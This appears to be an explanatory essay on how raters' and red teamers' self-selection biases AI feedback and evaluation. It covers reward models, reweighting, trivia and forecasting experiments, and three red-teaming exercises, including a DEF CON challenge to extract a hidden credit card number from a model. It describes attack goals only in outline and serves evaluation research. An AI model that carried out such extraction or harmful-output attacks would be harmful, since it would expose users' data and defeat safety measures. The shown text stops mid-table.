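# When Raters Choose Which AI Outputs to Evaluate: Selection Effects in Feedback and Testing

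## What changes when raters choose their own work

AI developers collect human judgements of their systems' outputs to train the systems and measure how well they work. The raters who supply these judgements may be paid workers, specialists, volunteers or ordinary users who click a button under a reply. In some projects, an organiser decides which rater judges which output, at random or by a rule (assignment). In many others, raters choose whether to take part and what to judge (self-selection). With self-selection, people tend to judge outputs on subjects they know or care about. Their choices also determine which outputs nobody judges, and survey statisticians have studied the consequences of such gaps for decades.

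### How human judgements enter an AI system

Much of the feedback used for training is preference data, which records which of two or more outputs a person preferred. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that nobody can write a formula for what people want from a chatbot. But telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, so the developer shows a rater two replies to the same prompt and asks which is better. The rater may answer on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, or on a finer scale with no tie. For training, developers commonly reduce the answer to a win or loss.

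Those wins and losses go into a reward model, a separate model that learns to predict which outputs people will prefer. The standard version, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) set out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, gives each reply (together with its prompt) a score r and converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

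If two replies have equal scores, the reward model predicts that raters are equally likely to choose either one. If one reply scores a point higher, the predicted chance that raters choose it is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce replies that score highly, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. From then on, the reward model takes the place of the raters, including on prompts that no rater saw.

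Evaluators use the judgements more directly when they measure models. They may count how often raters find a fault, or how often they prefer one model to another, as the public website Arena does with its visitors' votes. Consumer products collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Large paid workforces also supply judgements. Lambert notes that professionals produce the datasets for the most popular language models, and Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, relays a 404 Media report that OpenAI uses human "AI trainers" much as Google uses its thousands of quality raters. AI models now supply some of the judgements too, but outsiders do not know what proportion.

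Discussions of bias in feedback and testing usually concern who is in the pool of raters. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared the opinions that reward models favour on controversial topics with those of different social groups, and found several groups poorly matched. A developer worried about this may want to recruit differently, but recruitment doesn't determine which outputs raters then choose to evaluate, which is the subject of this section. For example, a perfectly representative panel of adults could still spend all its time rating recipes.

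The two problems can look alike in the data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine medical experts and laypeople using the same chatbot. The experts ask about niche topics, receive replies full of jargon, and like jargon more than laypeople do. Most of the evidence about jargon therefore comes from people who like it. Adding laypeople to the pool would not fix this while everyone writes their own prompts, because the laypeople would still ask about other things.

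### Four choices

A rater may be able to choose whether to take part, which item to rate, whether to finish or skip it, and whether to submit the result. An organiser can allow any of these choices and rule out the others. Most of the figures on how people use them come from crowdsourcing, which means paying many online workers small sums for small tasks.

People decide whether to take part based partly on how they expect to be treated. In a checklist of biases in the *Proceedings of the CSCW 2021 Workshop* (2021), Draws and colleagues warn that workers who doubt they will get paid avoid a task or leave it early, which skews the mix of people who remain. In the experiments in *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016), long-term crowd workers also opted out of tasks when they saw a high risk that the client would reject their work.

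Raters can choose an item by picking it from a list or, on a chatbot, by writing the prompt. Draws and colleagues describe how crowd workers select tasks as "often fairly arbitrary". They mean this as a criticism, since people end up doing work they have no skill for. But arbitrary selection would help anyone estimating a fault rate, because a choice unrelated to the faults does not distort the estimate.

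*In Crowd Veritas* (2025) describes a misinformation-labelling task in which 75% of 2,742 workers abandoned the work, 11% completed it, and the rest failed a quality check. Nearly all of those who abandoned it left after the first statement. In a similar task in *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* (2021), 52% of 681 workers abandoned the work, about half of them straight after the opening questionnaire, before judging anything. Leaving that early changes only the pool of raters. It is more troubling when workers leave because of the item they are asked to judge. *Exploring Microtask Crowdsourcing as a Means of Fault Localization* (2016) asked workers to find bugs in code, and of the 106 who gave a reason for quitting, themselves a self-selected group, 69 said the task was too difficult. If hard items are also the most likely to be faulty, quitting removes the judgements that matter most.

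Raters' last choice is whether to submit anything. *CrowdSim* (2021) summarises earlier research on software contests, which found that only 24% of the people who register for a task submit anything, and that experienced workers submit more often. Chatbot users give feedback far less often. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on the optional heart-shaped "Love" reactions in Meta's chatbot, which about 0.1% of its messages receive. They counted every other message in the sample as a zero, which might mean that the user disliked the reply, or liked it but didn't react.

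For a given rater and item, the chance of a judgement is the product of the chances at each step, so a preference at any one step is enough to bias the result. If raters open faulty and sound outputs equally often but are twice as likely to submit a verdict on a faulty one, the data will look the same as if they had sought out faulty outputs to open.

### A thousand outputs

Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Take 1,000 outputs of a chatbot as the target population, the full set about which somebody wants a conclusion. Of these, 200 are medical and 20% of them are faulty; the other 800 are everyday requests, of which 5% are faulty. That makes 80 faulty outputs, a true rate of 8%. Raters judge 100 outputs of their own choosing. Medical questions interest them, so they pick 60 medical outputs and 40 everyday ones. Assume for now that they judge correctly whatever they pick, since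 differences in skill would move the numbers again, and that within each topic they pick without regard to quality. On average they will find this:

| Topic | Outputs | Faulty | Picked | Faults found | Selection probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 200 | 40 | 60 | 12 | 0.30 |
| Everyday | 800 | 40 | 40 | 2 | 0.05 |
| All | 1,000 | 80 (8%) | 100 | 14 (14%) | |

The raw rate is 14%, nearly double the true rate, even though every judgement is correct. The selection probability in the last column is the chance that raters will judge a given item. They were six times as likely to judge a given medical output as an everyday one.

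Reweighting undoes this by counting each judged item in inverse proportion to its selection probability. The idea goes back to Horvitz and Thompson in 1952. In the form that Kang and Schafer (2008) give in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, it is

reweighted mean = Σ (yᵢ / πᵢ) ÷ Σ (1 / πᵢ)

where both sums run over the judged items, yᵢ is 1 if item i is faulty and 0 if it is sound, and πᵢ is its selection probability. Here the top line is 12/0.30 + 2/0.05 = 80 and the bottom line is 60/0.30 + 40/0.05 = 1,000. The answer is 8%, as it should be.

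The correction depends on knowing that the 1,000 outputs split 200 to 800, which nobody could have learned from the raters' picks. Wu (2022), in *Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples*, makes the general point that nobody can correct the bias of a volunteer survey from the sample alone. When an algorithm selects the outputs, its operator may be able to log the selection probabilities, but when people browse and choose for themselves, there is no such record and an analyst has to estimate the probabilities.

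Small probabilities also make the estimate unstable. Each everyday output in the example counts for 20, so one more fault among the 40 would move the estimate from 8% to 10%. Errors in the estimated probabilities make it less accurate still. Kang and Schafer simulated a population in which half the values were missing and gave the analyst slightly scrambled versions of the variables that drove the selection. The resulting selection model seemed reasonable, and its predictions correlated at about 0.9 with the right ones, but the reweighted estimates were biased and far less precise.

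### When the choice depends on the fault

Raters may also select outputs by quality within a topic. Suppose they still judge 60 medical outputs, but pick faulty ones at twice the rate of sound ones, perhaps because a strange dosage is easy to notice. They then judge 20 of the 40 faulty medical outputs and 40 of the 160 sound ones, so the observed medical fault rate is 20 out of 60, or 33%. Reweighting by topic gives 0.2 × 33.3% + 0.8 × 5% = 10.7%. This is closer than the raw figure, which is now 22%, but still a third above the true rate.

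Statisticians call this "missing not at random", meaning that the chance that a judgement is missing depends on what it would have been, even after accounting for known features (here, the topic). *Principled missing data methods for researchers* illustrates the milder case, confusingly called "missing at random", with a calculus course in which students with low scores on the opening test are more likely to drop out before the final one. If dropping out depends only on the opening score, an analyst can estimate the missing results by comparing students with equal opening scores. If some students leave because they can tell they would fail the final test, the same comparison gives misleading estimates.

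A sample with 20 faults in 60 medical outputs could come from raters who favour faults when the true medical rate is 20%, or from indifferent raters when it is 33%. This is why Wu says the assumption cannot be tested from the sample itself. As a partial check, he suggests taking another variable that resembles the one of interest and seeing whether it relates to the known features in the same way in the volunteer sample as in a random sample. For chatbot outputs, that variable might be an automatic error flag. A large discrepancy is a strong warning, though agreement proves little about the faults themselves.

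Given the true probabilities, 0.5 for faulty medical outputs and 0.25 for sound ones, the formula would return 8% again. To estimate those probabilities, an analyst must model how a rater's choice depends on whether the output is faulty. *Two-stage maximum likelihood approach for item-level missing data in regression* notes that each case needs a new model. *Statistical Inference with Nonignorable Non-Probability Survey Samples* (2024) applies this kind of modeling to volunteer surveys by assuming a particular mathematical form for both participation and participants' answers. This approach is legitimate, but it replaces one assumption with others.

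### When nobody picks a topic

Suppose instead that all 100 picks are everyday outputs, and the raters find 5 faults. Medical outputs now have a selection probability of zero, so their weight would be one divided by zero. There are also no medical judgements to weight. The organiser can conclude only that the overall fault rate lies between 4%, if no medical output is faulty, and 24%, if every one is. Another thousand everyday judgements would not narrow that range much.

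Reweighting requires every item in the target population to have some chance of selection. Chen, Li and Wu call this the positivity assumption in *Dealing with undercoverage for non-probability survey samples*. Wu distinguishes two cases in which it can seem to fail. A survey of shoppers at a city's malls may be usable if the people who happened to visit resemble a random draw from the city, because then everyone had some chance of selection. But if a fifth of a population has neither internet access nor an email address, an online survey gives those people no chance of selection, and Wu sees "no simple fix" for this.

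Coverage is the share of the target population, by topic or type of failure, that raters have examined at all. Measured coverage depends on how fine the categories are. If the 60 medical picks include no question about doses for children, a table with a single "medical" category won't show the gap, and reweighting will assign those questions the fault rate of the other medical outputs. Collecting more self-selected picks doesn't solve the problem either. Wu cites work by Meng showing that a self-selected sample covering 80% of a population can give a worse estimate than a small random one.

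### Three uses for the same judgements

How much harm any of this does depends on what the judgements are for.

Estimating a rate is the most demanding use of raters' judgements. Every output needs a known, nonzero chance of being chosen, and once known features are accounted for, the choice can't depend on what the judgement would be. Otherwise, collecting more judgements won't remove the error.

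The selection that spoiled the estimate helps when the goal is to find unknown failures. A random 100 of the 1,000 outputs would contain 8 faults on average. The raters who favoured medical topics found 14, and those who also tended to pick faulty medical outputs found 22. Red teaming, the deliberate attempt to make an AI system fail, depends on this kind of selection. But raters can find many faults of a familiar kind and still miss kinds that no one thought to look for.

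The data used to train a reward model need not contain topics in their true proportions, but it does need varied combinations of prompt, reply and rater. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that no dataset can include every possible text, so the positivity condition has to hold for the underlying features of texts instead. They tested what happens when it fails, using a public dataset in which some raters judged ordinary requests for helpfulness and others judged provocative prompts for harmlessness. When the training data paired each kind of rater only with its own kind of prompt, three different reward models all did well on those familiar pairings. But when predicting what the helpfulness raters would prefer on provocative prompts, or what the harmlessness raters would prefer on ordinary requests, all three fell below 55% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Accuracy on these unfamiliar pairings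 rose as the training data mixed the prompts more evenly. The experimenters could mix them because the dataset included synthetic labels for pairings that real raters had never judged, and they also gave the models each rater's goal as an input. A company that trains on whatever its users happen to ask and rate starts without those labels or a record of each rater's goal.

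## Trivia players and forecasters who pick their questions

Amazon's Mechanical Turk is a website where clients post small paid tasks and workers choose which to do from a list. In 2010 the list held around 100,000 tasks at a time, with ten groups of identical tasks to a page. In *Task Search in a Human Computation Market*, Chilton, Horton and colleagues (2010) copied the top pages of the list about every 30 seconds and recorded how quickly tasks disappeared. Workers mostly took tasks from the first page when the list was sorted by newest, and from the first two pages when it was sorted by most work available. Some clients kept reposting their tasks automatically to stay near the top.

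The same researchers then posted one short survey in four versions, some much easier to find than others. The best-placed version paid one cent, yet it recruited workers roughly 30 times as fast as the worst-placed one, which paid five cents. A quarter of the respondents found the survey beyond page ten, even though workers complained that the site sent them back to page one after every task.

Somebody who takes a task from page one hasn't compared it with the tasks on page 40, so the choice is weak evidence of what that person knows. The tasks on page 40 are unlikely to be selected even if the ideal worker for them is online. To learn how people use a choice when they can see every option, an experimenter has to show them the whole list and give a similar group no choice.

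### A hundred questions, 25 answers each

*Metacognitively Wise Crowds*, Bennett's doctoral thesis (2020), describes experiments of this kind, first published in a 2018 paper with Aaron Benjamin, Percy Mistry and Mark Steyvers. Mechanical Turk workers saw 100 two-choice general-knowledge questions in blocks of 20 and rated how difficult each one looked. In each block, about half of the participants then picked five questions to answer, while a computer picked five at random for the others, so everyone answered 25 in total. One experiment used easy questions (which is the largest continent, North America or Asia?) and another used hard ones (why do the Sun and the planets all rotate in the same direction?). The team later repeated the easy experiment with new participants and let some of them answer as many questions as they liked.

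Bennett scored each group both as a crowd and person by person. Majority accuracy is the share of questions that most of the people who answered got right. A tie earned half a point, as did a question nobody answered, on the reasoning that a crowd with no knowledge could still toss a coin. The last column below shows majority accuracy if unanswered questions earn nothing.

| Questions | Who picked them | Individual accuracy | Majority accuracy | Unanswered | Majority accuracy if unanswered = wrong |
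|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Computer | 67% | 73.0% | 0 | 73.0% |
| Easy | Participant, 25 | 86% | 82.5% | 7 | 79.0% |
| Hard | Computer | 49% | 46.0% | 0 | 46.0% |
| Hard | Participant, 25 | 54% | 58.5% | 1 | 58.0% |
| Easy, repeat | Computer | 69% | 78.5% | 0 | 78.5% |
| Easy, repeat | Participant, 25 | 84% | 76.0% | 7 | 72.5% |
| Easy, repeat | Participant, no limit | 83% | 82.0% | 0 | 82.0% |

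In the original easy experiment, the choosers were far more accurate as individuals, and their majority led by 9.5 points. Of those points, 3.5 came from the coin-flip rule, which gave the choosers half marks on seven questions that nobody chose. *A Bayesian model of knowledge and metacognitive control* (Bennett, Benjamin and Steyvers, 2017) marked the same seven as wrong, which cut the lead to six points. Which rule is fairer depends on the use. Half marks make sense in a quiz, where a blank is as good as a guess. But if the items are chatbot outputs being checked for faults, any fault in a skipped output goes undetected, so half marks seem generous.

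Majority accuracy is also a blunt measure, since the majority's answer to nearly every question is either right or wrong. Bennett reports the strength of evidence as a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are if the groups differ than if they don't. For majority accuracy on the easy questions, it is only 1.9. A finer measure is the share of people who answered each question correctly, averaged over the questions. This was 79% with choice and 67% without, with a Bayes factor above 4,800.

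The results were weaker on the hard questions. Choosers were individually about five points more accurate, but the Bayes factor of 0.54 slightly favours no difference. Their majority was 12.5 points more accurate than the assigned group's, with a Bayes factor of only about 4. The assigned group's majority did no better than chance on these questions, so the choosers probably didn't have much knowledge to draw on.

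The repeat of the easy experiment had mixed results. People who picked 25 questions were again much more accurate than people who were assigned theirs, but their majority answers scored 2.5 points lower. The choosers had again left seven questions blank, and if those are marked wrong, they trail by six points, the same margin by which choosers led the first time. Their average share of right answers was still higher, at 74% to 69%, but the Bayes factor for that comparison was 0.61.

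People with no limit answered 44 questions each on average, and as a group they left none unanswered. They were about as accurate as those who picked 25, and Bennett concludes that unlimited choice has "several advantages and no obvious disadvantages". But these 36 people gave nearly 1,600 answers, while the 43 people in the assigned group gave 1,075. More answers usually make a majority vote more accurate and leave fewer questions unanswered. They shouldn't raise the average share of right answers, which was also higher with unlimited choice (76% against 69%, with a Bayes factor of 72). So choice probably did improve the answers, but the complete coverage may be due largely to the number of answers.

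### Easy questions and familiar ones

People mostly picked questions that everyone thought were easy. Across the 100 questions, the average difficulty rating correlated at about −0.9 with how often people chose a question, in both the easy and hard sets. This spreads effort inefficiently, because a crowd needs the least help with questions that everyone finds easy.

They also picked questions that suited their own knowledge. In the easy experiment, when participants rated a question as easier than their peers did, they picked it 38% of the time, compared with 25% for random picking. Choice raised individual accuracy by 19 points, or by 12 if every question counts equally, however many people answered it. So roughly seven points came from people picking the easier questions more often, and much of the rest presumably came from people picking questions that they in particular could answer.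 Bennett and colleagues also compared the two groups question by question and still found strong evidence that the choosers were more accurate.

The choosers' 86% greatly overstates how much they know. The experimenters had divided people at random, so the two groups should have known about equally much, but the assigned group got only 67%. The choosers' missing answers are missing not at random, so a fair comparison of the groups needs a model of how the choosers decided which questions to skip.

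Bennett and colleagues built one. It has a skill level θᵢ for each person i and a familiarity level ηⱼ for each question j. The chance that a person believes they know a question is

P(δᵢⱼ = 1) = σ(θᵢ + ηⱼ)

where δᵢⱼ is 1 if they believe it and 0 if they don't, and σ is the same S-shaped function that converts score differences into probabilities in a reward model. When people choose, they draw questions from the block with

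P(i picks j) ∝ δᵢⱼ + κ

If κ is close to zero, people pick almost only questions they believe they know. As κ grows, their picks approach a random draw. Each question also has two probabilities of a correct answer, one for people who believe they know it and one for people who don't, so the belief can be wrong.

In the fitted model, average skill is practically the same in both groups, at 0.00 among the choosers and −0.09 in the assigned group. The model predicts accuracies of 79% for the choosers and 67% for the assigned group, so most, but not all, of the choosers' advantage can be explained without assuming that they knew more. The researchers had a randomly assigned group that had answered the same questions, which most organisers who rely on volunteers lack.

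They also used the model to simulate other question sets. When the questions varied more in difficulty, the choosers' individual accuracy went up but their crowd's accuracy went down, because everybody avoided the same hard questions. Large differences in skill between people protected the crowd against this. In the real data, the researchers could fill the gaps by adding one answer from the assigned group to each question that no chooser had answered, and this mixed crowd did well on all the questions.

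### Forecasters and the ten least popular questions

Forecasters have less information to guide their choice of questions than trivia players, who may already know the answers. Nobody knows the answer to a forecasting question when it opens, and forecasters can research it after choosing it.

Bennett studied this in a competition run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence services. From 2017 to early 2020, competing teams combined human forecasts with algorithms. Bennett's team, SAGE, had about 600 Mechanical Turk workers a week. Each made five forecasts, two on questions they hadn't answered before and three that updated earlier forecasts. The thesis covers the last nine months, which included 399 questions, such as whether Libya would set a date for elections.

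At first the forecasters could choose any open question. After seven weeks, 54% of their forecasts had gone to the most popular quarter of the 111 questions available. Some of the other questions had as few as five forecasters after a full week. To see whether the popular questions needed so many forecasts, Bennett took the 18 questions with known outcomes and deleted forecasts at random until no question had more than 75. This removed half the forecasts but made the team's error score less than 1% worse.

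So from week 8, people looking for a new question saw a menu of only the ten with the fewest forecasters. By the end, the most popular quarter of questions had 40% of the team's forecasts, down 14 points. In a comparison group that IARPA ran without the menu, the share fell from 52% to 47%. If the team's share would otherwise have fallen by the same amount, the menu accounts for about nine of the 14 points. The menu couldn't have spread forecasts completely evenly, because people could still update their forecasts on old questions.

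The competition measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up squared errors over the possible answers to a question:

Brier score = Σ (fₖ − oₖ)²

Here fₖ is the probability that the forecaster gave to answer k, and oₖ is 1 if that answer came true and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. A person who gives "yes" 70% and "no" 30% scores 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 if the answer is yes, and 0.98 if it is no. Splitting the probability evenly scores 0.5 either way. IARPA modified the score for questions with ordered answers, so that near misses were penalized less, and averaged it over all the days a question was open, so a team scored better if it was right early.

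| Period | Questions | SAGE | Comparison group | SAGE's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–7, free choice | 94 | 0.389 | 0.349 | 0.040 worse |
| Week 8 onwards, menu of ten | 295 | 0.319 | 0.345 | 0.026 better |

SAGE went from clearly behind to somewhat ahead, while the comparison group barely moved. That looks like a success for the menu, but the Bayes factor for the change is 0.99, which means that the data are equally probable whether or not anything changed. Scores vary so much from question to question that nearly 400 questions were too few to settle it. (A conventional significance test would have just passed the usual 5% threshold, so a reader's verdict may depend on which kind of statistics they trust.)

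Even a larger Bayes factor would not have identified the cause. Everyone on the team got the menu at the same time, and different questions were open before and after. Anything else that changed for SAGE but not for the comparison group after week 7 would show up in the same two rows. The numbers do make it unlikely that the menu made the forecasts much worse, which had been the worry about taking choice away.

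### What a forecaster's choices reveal

Letting forecasters choose their questions also makes it harder to tell who is skilled. Suppose two equally skilled forecasters average Brier scores of 0.1 on predictable questions and 0.5 on uncertain ones. If one picks four predictable questions for every uncertain one, and the other does the reverse, their overall scores will be 0.18 and 0.42. According to *An IRT forecasting model*, people tend to choose subjects they think they know and events that look easy to predict, so their Brier scores typically overstate their expertise. Organisers therefore usually adjust scores for question difficulty, as *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) explains.

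The questions people choose can also be evidence of their skill. *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment* (Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, 2017) added question selection to a statistical model of forecasting ability. It found that good forecasters tend to select more questions than bad ones, and that estimates of skill were better when they used people's selections as well as their forecasts.

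Better forecasters may answer more questions because they correctly recognise that they can handle more subjects. They may also work harder or get better with practice, in which case the number of questions they answer is weak evidence of whether they know their limits. Merkle and colleagues suggest that their model could be used to give people a new incentive to take part. That use might make the model less valuable, since weak forecasters who knew about the incentive could answer more questions too.

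### Knowing what one knows

Letting people choose their questions helps a crowd only if they can tell which ones they are likely to get right, an ability psychologists call metacognition. Bennett points out that people who are overconfident about everything can still choose well if they are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. On questions where confident answers tend to be wrong, free choice could make the crowd less accurate than random assignment would.

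The condition seems to hold reasonably well for trivia, but Widmer, Summerville and colleagues (2021) found little sign of it in forecasting. In *Effects of Choice Restriction on Accuracy and User Experience*, they asked 270 novices to forecast three questions each from a menu of 3, 5, 10, 15 or 25, so those with a menu of three had no choice. People with the full menu of 25 apparently picked subjects they felt they knew, since they reported more prior knowledge of their topics than people with no choice, but their forecasts were no more accurate.

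The researchers suggest that forecasting requires a different kind of self-knowledge, knowing what one is good at predicting or researching. The novices may also have known too little about any of the topics for choice to matter. With around 50 people per menu, the study could have missed a small effect, and an hour-long session can't show whether people who dislike their questions stop forecasting over the following months. People with no choice enjoyed the task less than people with a menu of 15.

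Judging a chatbot's answers can resemble either trivia or forecasting. A pharmacist may see at once that a dose is wrong, much as a trivia player recognises a continent. Checking a long research report takes work, and the person who volunteers for it may have little idea beforehand how well they will do.

Bennett also tried to measure directly how well people know the limits of their knowledge, using unanswerable questions about made-up things, such as the main symptom of "Seradot's disease". Thirty-five people saw six of these questions scattered among 94 ordinary ones and could skip any question. They skipped 43% of the unanswerable questions and 8% of the ordinary ones, so they could tell the difference to some extent, but they still answered more than half of the unanswerable ones.

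People who skipped more of the fake questions were also more accurate on the real ones (correlation 0.48). The seven who skipped all six averaged 81% correct, compared with 73% for the whole group. In a repeat with 32 new people, the correlation was 0.58, although only two skipped all six.

An organiser could use fake questions to pick a small, reliable crowd before anybody has a track record. It is less certain whether they work better than an ordinary quiz. Bennett drew 10,000 random sets of six ordinary questions and, for each set, formed a crowd from the people who got all six right. In the original experiment, about a third of those crowds did at least as well as the crowd that had skipped the fake questions. In the repeat, only about 2% did, but the crowd that had skipped the fake questions had just two people.

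The test also does not separate self-knowledge from caution well. People who skipped the fake questions also skipped more of the real ones, and somebody who skipped everything would get a perfect score. A person's accuracy on the questions they chose to answer depends partly on which ones they skipped, so a group of cautious people could be very accurate while answering few questions.

Bennett found the same pattern, though somewhat weaker, in data from a 2003 experiment at Ben-Gurion University in Israel. Students took a multiple-choice test with 34 real questions and six unanswerable ones. They could skip questions, and those who scored in the top half earned extra course credit. Of the 92 students, 52 answered all six unanswerable questions.

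## Red teamers who pick which harms to look for

Unlike trivia players, who choose from prewritten questions, red teamers may have no list to choose from, because nobody knows in advance everything that an AI system could get wrong. An organiser can let them decide what to look for, give them a list of harms to choose from, or tell each of them what to look for. Three well-documented exercises between 2022 and 2024 each used a different approach.

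*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic asked crowd workers to talk to its chatbots and "make the AI behave badly" in whatever way they liked. In August 2023, visitors to DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, picked from 21 challenges, and the organisers published the counts in a slide deck, *Generative Red Team Challenge*. In an exercise that Google DeepMind ran in January 2024, described in *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a program generated the instructions for every conversation.

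| | Anthropic, 2022 | DEF CON, 2023 | STAR, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red teamers | 324 crowd workers | 2,244 visitors | 225 recruits |
| Conversations | 38,961 | 17,469 | 8,360 |
| Harm to look for | Free choice | Choice of 21 challenges | Random draw |
| Topic of conversation | Free choice | Free within the challenge | Free choice |
| AI model | Random draw | Random draw | One model |
| Reward | Mostly per set of five conversations | Points and prizes | Pay by the hour |

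### What people do with a free choice

Anthropic's workers could do as many sets of conversations as they wanted, and about 50 of the 324 produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Those 50 averaged about 620 attacks each, while the rest averaged fewer than 30. So although all the workers could choose their topics, the data mostly show what about 50 people thought of or felt like trying.

To see which harms the workers had chosen, Ganguli and colleagues asked reviewers to label a random sample of 1,000 attacks with up to two of 20 topics each. The most common were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and unethical but non-violent behaviour such as lying. Reviewers also often used the label "Other", which suggests that the workers thought of harms that whoever wrote the list had not. This is an argument for letting workers choose freely.

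The workers also missed some harms. The models had learned partly from computer code, but the team saw no attacks that asked for harmful code. Anthropic staff, testing informally, found successful kinds of attack that don't appear in the workers' data. The researchers think more specialists might have filled the gap. The team could also have mentioned code in the instructions, but they had kept these vague to encourage creativity, and they say it is unclear how specific to be.

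In the trivia experiments, people mostly picked questions they could answer, but some of Anthropic's workers asked for dangerous technical instructions when they may not have known enough to tell whether the chatbot's answer would work. Even on less technical subjects, the workers and three later reviewers often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded. Their agreement on a yes-or-no verdict was 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

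The data can still be used to compare models with each other. The computer decided which model each worker talked to, and the workers didn't know which it was, so every model faced a broadly similar mix of people and ideas. The team found that models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback became harder to attack as they got larger, even after adjusting for each worker's skill and how harmful the planned attack was. But this result applies only to the kinds of attack these workers tried. Nobody could use the same data to estimate how often any of the models misbehaves in ordinary use, or to predict how it would respond to requests for harmful code.

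A menu solves part of the problem by showing people harms they would never have thought of, but they may still not try them. An even split at DEF CON would have given each challenge about 830 conversations. The most popular challenge, getting the model to reveal a hidden credit card number, had 2,350. The least popular, with 191, asked visitors to show that a model answered similar questions inconsistently because it was overcorrecting for a minority group. The top five challenges, about a quarter of the menu, accounted for 44% of the conversations. The forecasters on Bennett's team also concentrated on popular questions, somewhat more heavily than the DEF CON visitors did.

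There are several plausible reasons. Anyone can see whether a credit card number has appeared, but showing overcorrection takes at least two replies and an argument about how they differ. For the second least popular challenge, with 275 conversations, visitors had to elicit false information about citizens' rights that graders could check against Wikipedia. The visitors were also at a hacker conference and may have preferred security puzzles. The counts don't distinguish between these explanations, but which one is right hardly matters for coverage.

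The counts also don't show which faults were most common. Graders accepted 2,702 of the 6,384 conversations that visitors submitted as successes (42%, though the organisers' summary gives 45%). Visitors decided what to submit, so the acceptance rate depends on their judgement as well as on the models. The eight models were hard to compare. According to the official summary in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied complete systems with extra layers of protection, and the published conversations don't carry the companies' names.

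### Rewards for easy finds

People who can choose their targets will respond to whatever the organiser rewards. Anthropic paid most of its workers between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations. Some of them wrote a template and filled in its blanks differently each time, which produced many near-identical attacks with little thought. Ganguli and colleagues attribute this to the pay, since workers earn more by finishing more tasks per hour. The dataset therefore contains less variety than one would expect from 38,961 attacks.

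DEF CON awarded points for accepted submissions, and the three highest scorers each won a $4,500 graphics processor. TechRepublic's *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* reports that visitors had 50-minute slots. With so little time, it made sense to look for faults that were quick to produce and easy to prove. But the winner had 21 accepted submissions, the same as the number of challenges, so the points may have encouraged the top scorers to try them all.

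The following year, participants instead had to find flaws that the model card did not already cover, according to *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, an account by a winner who works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington. A model card is a developer's description of what a model is for and how it should behave. The contest also offered a grand prize for the best single submission. Rules like these give people less reason to repeat a known fault 20 times, but somebody has to judge which flaws are new and which submission is best.

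Weidinger and colleagues warn that red teamers drift towards familiar or easily exploited weaknesses, and that rewarding easily identified harms makes this worse. They mention schemes that pay more for important finds, an idea that goes back to experiments in which people earned money for finding a model's confident errors. In STAR, they paid people for their time, so nobody gained by rushing, and didn't let them choose which harm to look for.

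### Drawing the harm at random

For each STAR conversation, the program drew one rule from Google's safety policy, and the red teamer had to get the chatbot to break it. The program also drew a level of aggression and a type of user to imitate, such as someone looking up information or seeking entertainment. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the program added a demographic group defined by race, gender or both. The red teamer then chose a topic and could get random suggestions if stuck.

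The organiser of such an exercise knows the chance that any rule or group comes up, so an analyst can compare how often the chatbot broke two rules without worrying that the better attackers preferred one of them. The team used this method to find that some combinations of race and gender drew more hateful or stereotyped output than the separate effects of race and gender would predict. If attackers had chosen freely, a rare combination might have come up too seldom for anyone to notice its effect.

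The attacks were spread fairly evenly over the groups, with shortfalls for non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men. These shortfalls arose because the team wanted members of each group to judge the conversations about that group, and it had not recruited enough people from these three.

STAR also tested whether people are better at attacking a model when the attack targets their own group, since they might be expected to know the relevant stereotypes. It assigned half of the attacks on each group to members of that group and half to outsiders. Members got the model to break the assigned rule in 26% of their conversations and outsiders in 29%, a difference well within chance. Group membership had a clearer effect on judging. Members of the targeted group considered the hate speech rule broken in 50% of conversations, compared with 41% for outsiders. For the stereotypes rule, the rates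 were 44% and 41%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Expertise may still help red teamers. These red teamers had to follow detailed instructions, and they might have made more use of what they knew if they could have chosen which weak spot to target. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that such instructions may make it harder for specialists to use their expertise, and suggest giving specialists the random draws only as starting points.

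### What users complain about

Assignment guarantees that somebody looks for the harms the designer chose, but the designer may have chosen the wrong ones. Weidinger and colleagues published a table that allows a rough check of this, although they didn't use it that way. They randomly sampled up to 4,000 conversations from each of the three exercises and added a sample of real conversations from 2023 in which users had flagged a chatbot's behaviour as undesirable. Software turned each conversation into numbers representing its content, placed it on a two-dimensional map, and divided the map into 20 clusters. Reviewers then read the clusters and named them by topic.

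The largest topic among the flagged conversations was "Advice, Recommendation", with 954 of 3,165. The same topic contained 20 of Anthropic's 3,767 conversations, 16 of DEF CON's 3,883 and 52 of STAR's 3,976. The percentages below come from the counts in the published table, with some topic names shortened.

| Topic | Flagged by users | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, recommendation | 30.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
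| Image analysis, software | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Refusal, AI training | 11.0% | 3.4% | 17.6% | 0.9% |
| Unable to respond | 5.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
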